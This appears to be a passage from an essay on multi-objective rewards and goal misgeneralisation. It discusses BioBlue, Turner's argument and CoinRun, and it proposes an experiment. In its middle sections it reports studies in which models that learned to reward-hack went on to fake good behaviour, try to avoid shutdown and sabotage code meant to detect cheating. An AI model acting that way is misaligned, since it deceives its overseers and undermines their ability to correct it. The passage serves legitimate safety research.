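People can also give a language model several objectives in its instructions, without any further training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether models then pursue all of them. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, four tasks:

- harvest a resource that regrows, without using it up
- keep one bodily quantity near a target while it drifts at random
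- keep two such quantities near their targets
- divide up to 10 units per step between two totals, each with diminishing returns

Each model did every task ten times, with 100 steps per run. After every step it received its rewards as text, with a separate number for each objective and no total. In the task with one bodily quantity, each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points each step for every unit of that distance. At 20 units too high, for example, it lost 200 points, so it could gain nothing by consuming more.

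Both models seemed to understand the instructions, and some runs went well to the end. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then pushed a quantity far past its target, pursued one objective and neglected another, or repeated the same few actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs themselves, so the study is better evidence of what the failures looked like than of how common they were.

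Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the models as resembling runaway optimisers, but they also suggest a simpler explanation. Each model had its full history of actions in its context, and language models tend to continue patterns. If a model has recently consumed 2, 3 and 4 units, then 5 is a natural next number, even if the model isn't maximising consumption. They cite a proposal by Meyerson and colleagues that replacing a long history with a short summary greatly improves performance on many tasks. Because the consumption tasks can be done without the history, an experimenter could remove it and see whether the runaway consumption stops.

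Whatever the cause, listing the objectives separately did not keep these models balanced. But the models only read the rewards and weren't trained on them, so the experiment can't show what goals training on a vector reward would produce. Newer models may also behave differently.

### From several rewards to several motives

The hope that several rewards would give a system goals that check one another depends on four premises:

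1. Training on several rewards produces a separate motive for each one.
2. Each motive is for what the designer meant to reward.
3. The motives go wrong in different situations.
4. When one motive goes wrong, the others are strong enough to stop it.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged the assumption behind the claim about separate motives in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a reward changes a network by strengthening whatever led to it, but doesn't thereby become the network's goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses to get the reward and leave the task unfinished when it could instead finish the task for no reward. The CoinRun agent supports his view, since it ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward.

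Turner later specified that the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards instead of planning with a learned model of the world. Critics reply that this scope excludes many important learners, and that language models that hack their rewards do seem to pursue reward. But a hack alone doesn't show that a model pursues reward. The model may use a trick because training strengthened that behavior, or because it expects the trick to earn reward. To tell which, an experimenter would have to offer the model a choice like the one in Turner's definition.

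Even if Turner is wrong, it is doubtful that separate reward channels would produce separate motives. If an engineer adds up the channels before training, the network can't tell there was more than one. A single objective can also produce many motives, as reproductive fitness did in animals. The number of reward channels therefore doesn't determine the number of motives. An engineer who wants separate motives has to build the separation into the system, for example by training a policy for each channel and combining their choices when the system acts.

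Each of those policies could still learn the wrong goal. If they all trained on levels with the coin at the right, they could all go wrong in the same new level. CoinRun's actor and critic did differ once the agent could pass through the wall, but neither had learned the right goal. The critic's falling estimate didn't stop the agent, because a critic of this kind helps train the actor but doesn't control it afterwards. To use the drop as a warning, an engineer would have had to build something that acted on it.

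The argument is therefore strongest for a system with separately trained policies, a rule that lets one policy stop another, and training data that separates each intended goal from its likely substitutes. Such data would also help an agent with a single reward.

### When learned cheating spreads

Damage to one motive may affect the others, although the idea of separate motives suggests it would not. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, review evidence that learning shortcuts on some tasks can lead a model to become deceptive or game human oversight on others. They suggest that the model learns a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task.

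In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on tasks such as writing poems and simple programs. The model then cheated on new kinds of tasks and sometimes did things unrelated to cheating, such as trying to avoid being shut down. It had learned to cheat by imitating examples rather than by discovering hacks through reward.

Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reinforcement learning directly. They taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. When it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to fake good behaviour. In 12 per cent of runs of one test, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. The researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses, so the results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it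 does in ordinary training.

The team also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misconduct, although the model still cheated. The reward scheme was the same in both cases, so what the model learned from its reward depended on the accompanying instructions. An engineer therefore can't predict a model's wider conduct from the list of rewards alone. A flaw in one channel, such as a weak test of code, could also damage behaviour that other channels were supposed to protect.

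### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the goals an agent learns from a single reward with those the same agent learns from a vector reward, so they provide no direct experimental evidence that splitting a reward makes learned goals more or less robust.

A modified CoinRun could provide some. The levels would contain a coin and a few hazards, and the experimenters would train three kinds of agent:

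- one that learns from the sum of the coin reward and the hazard penalty
- one with a separate value estimate for each, which it adds together to choose its actions
- one with two value estimates for arbitrary shares of the sum, such as 70 and 30 per cent

All three agents would have the same levels, the same amount of training and networks of similar size. The agent with arbitrary shares is a control. If it did as well as the agent with meaningful channels, the benefit would come from having extra outputs and not from separating the objectives.

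The experimenters would vary the share of training levels in which the coin is moved, from zero to 10 per cent, and repeat each run many times from different random starting points. After training, they would move the coin and record where each agent went. They could also block the usual route to test whether an agent was pursuing a goal or repeating a habit.

With no moved coins in training, seeking the coin and going right would earn the same amounts in every channel, so the rewards could not favour either goal. Separate channels might still affect which goal the network learns by changing which features it learns to detect. With a few moved coins, they could help more predictably, because hazard penalties that vary widely from level to level can obscure a missing coin reward in the total, while a coin critic would detect it clearly. If meaningful channels help, the agent that has them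 should learn to seek the coin from a smaller share of moved-coin levels than the other two agents need. If all three need the same share, engineers who want robust goals should vary the training levels more instead of adding reward channels.
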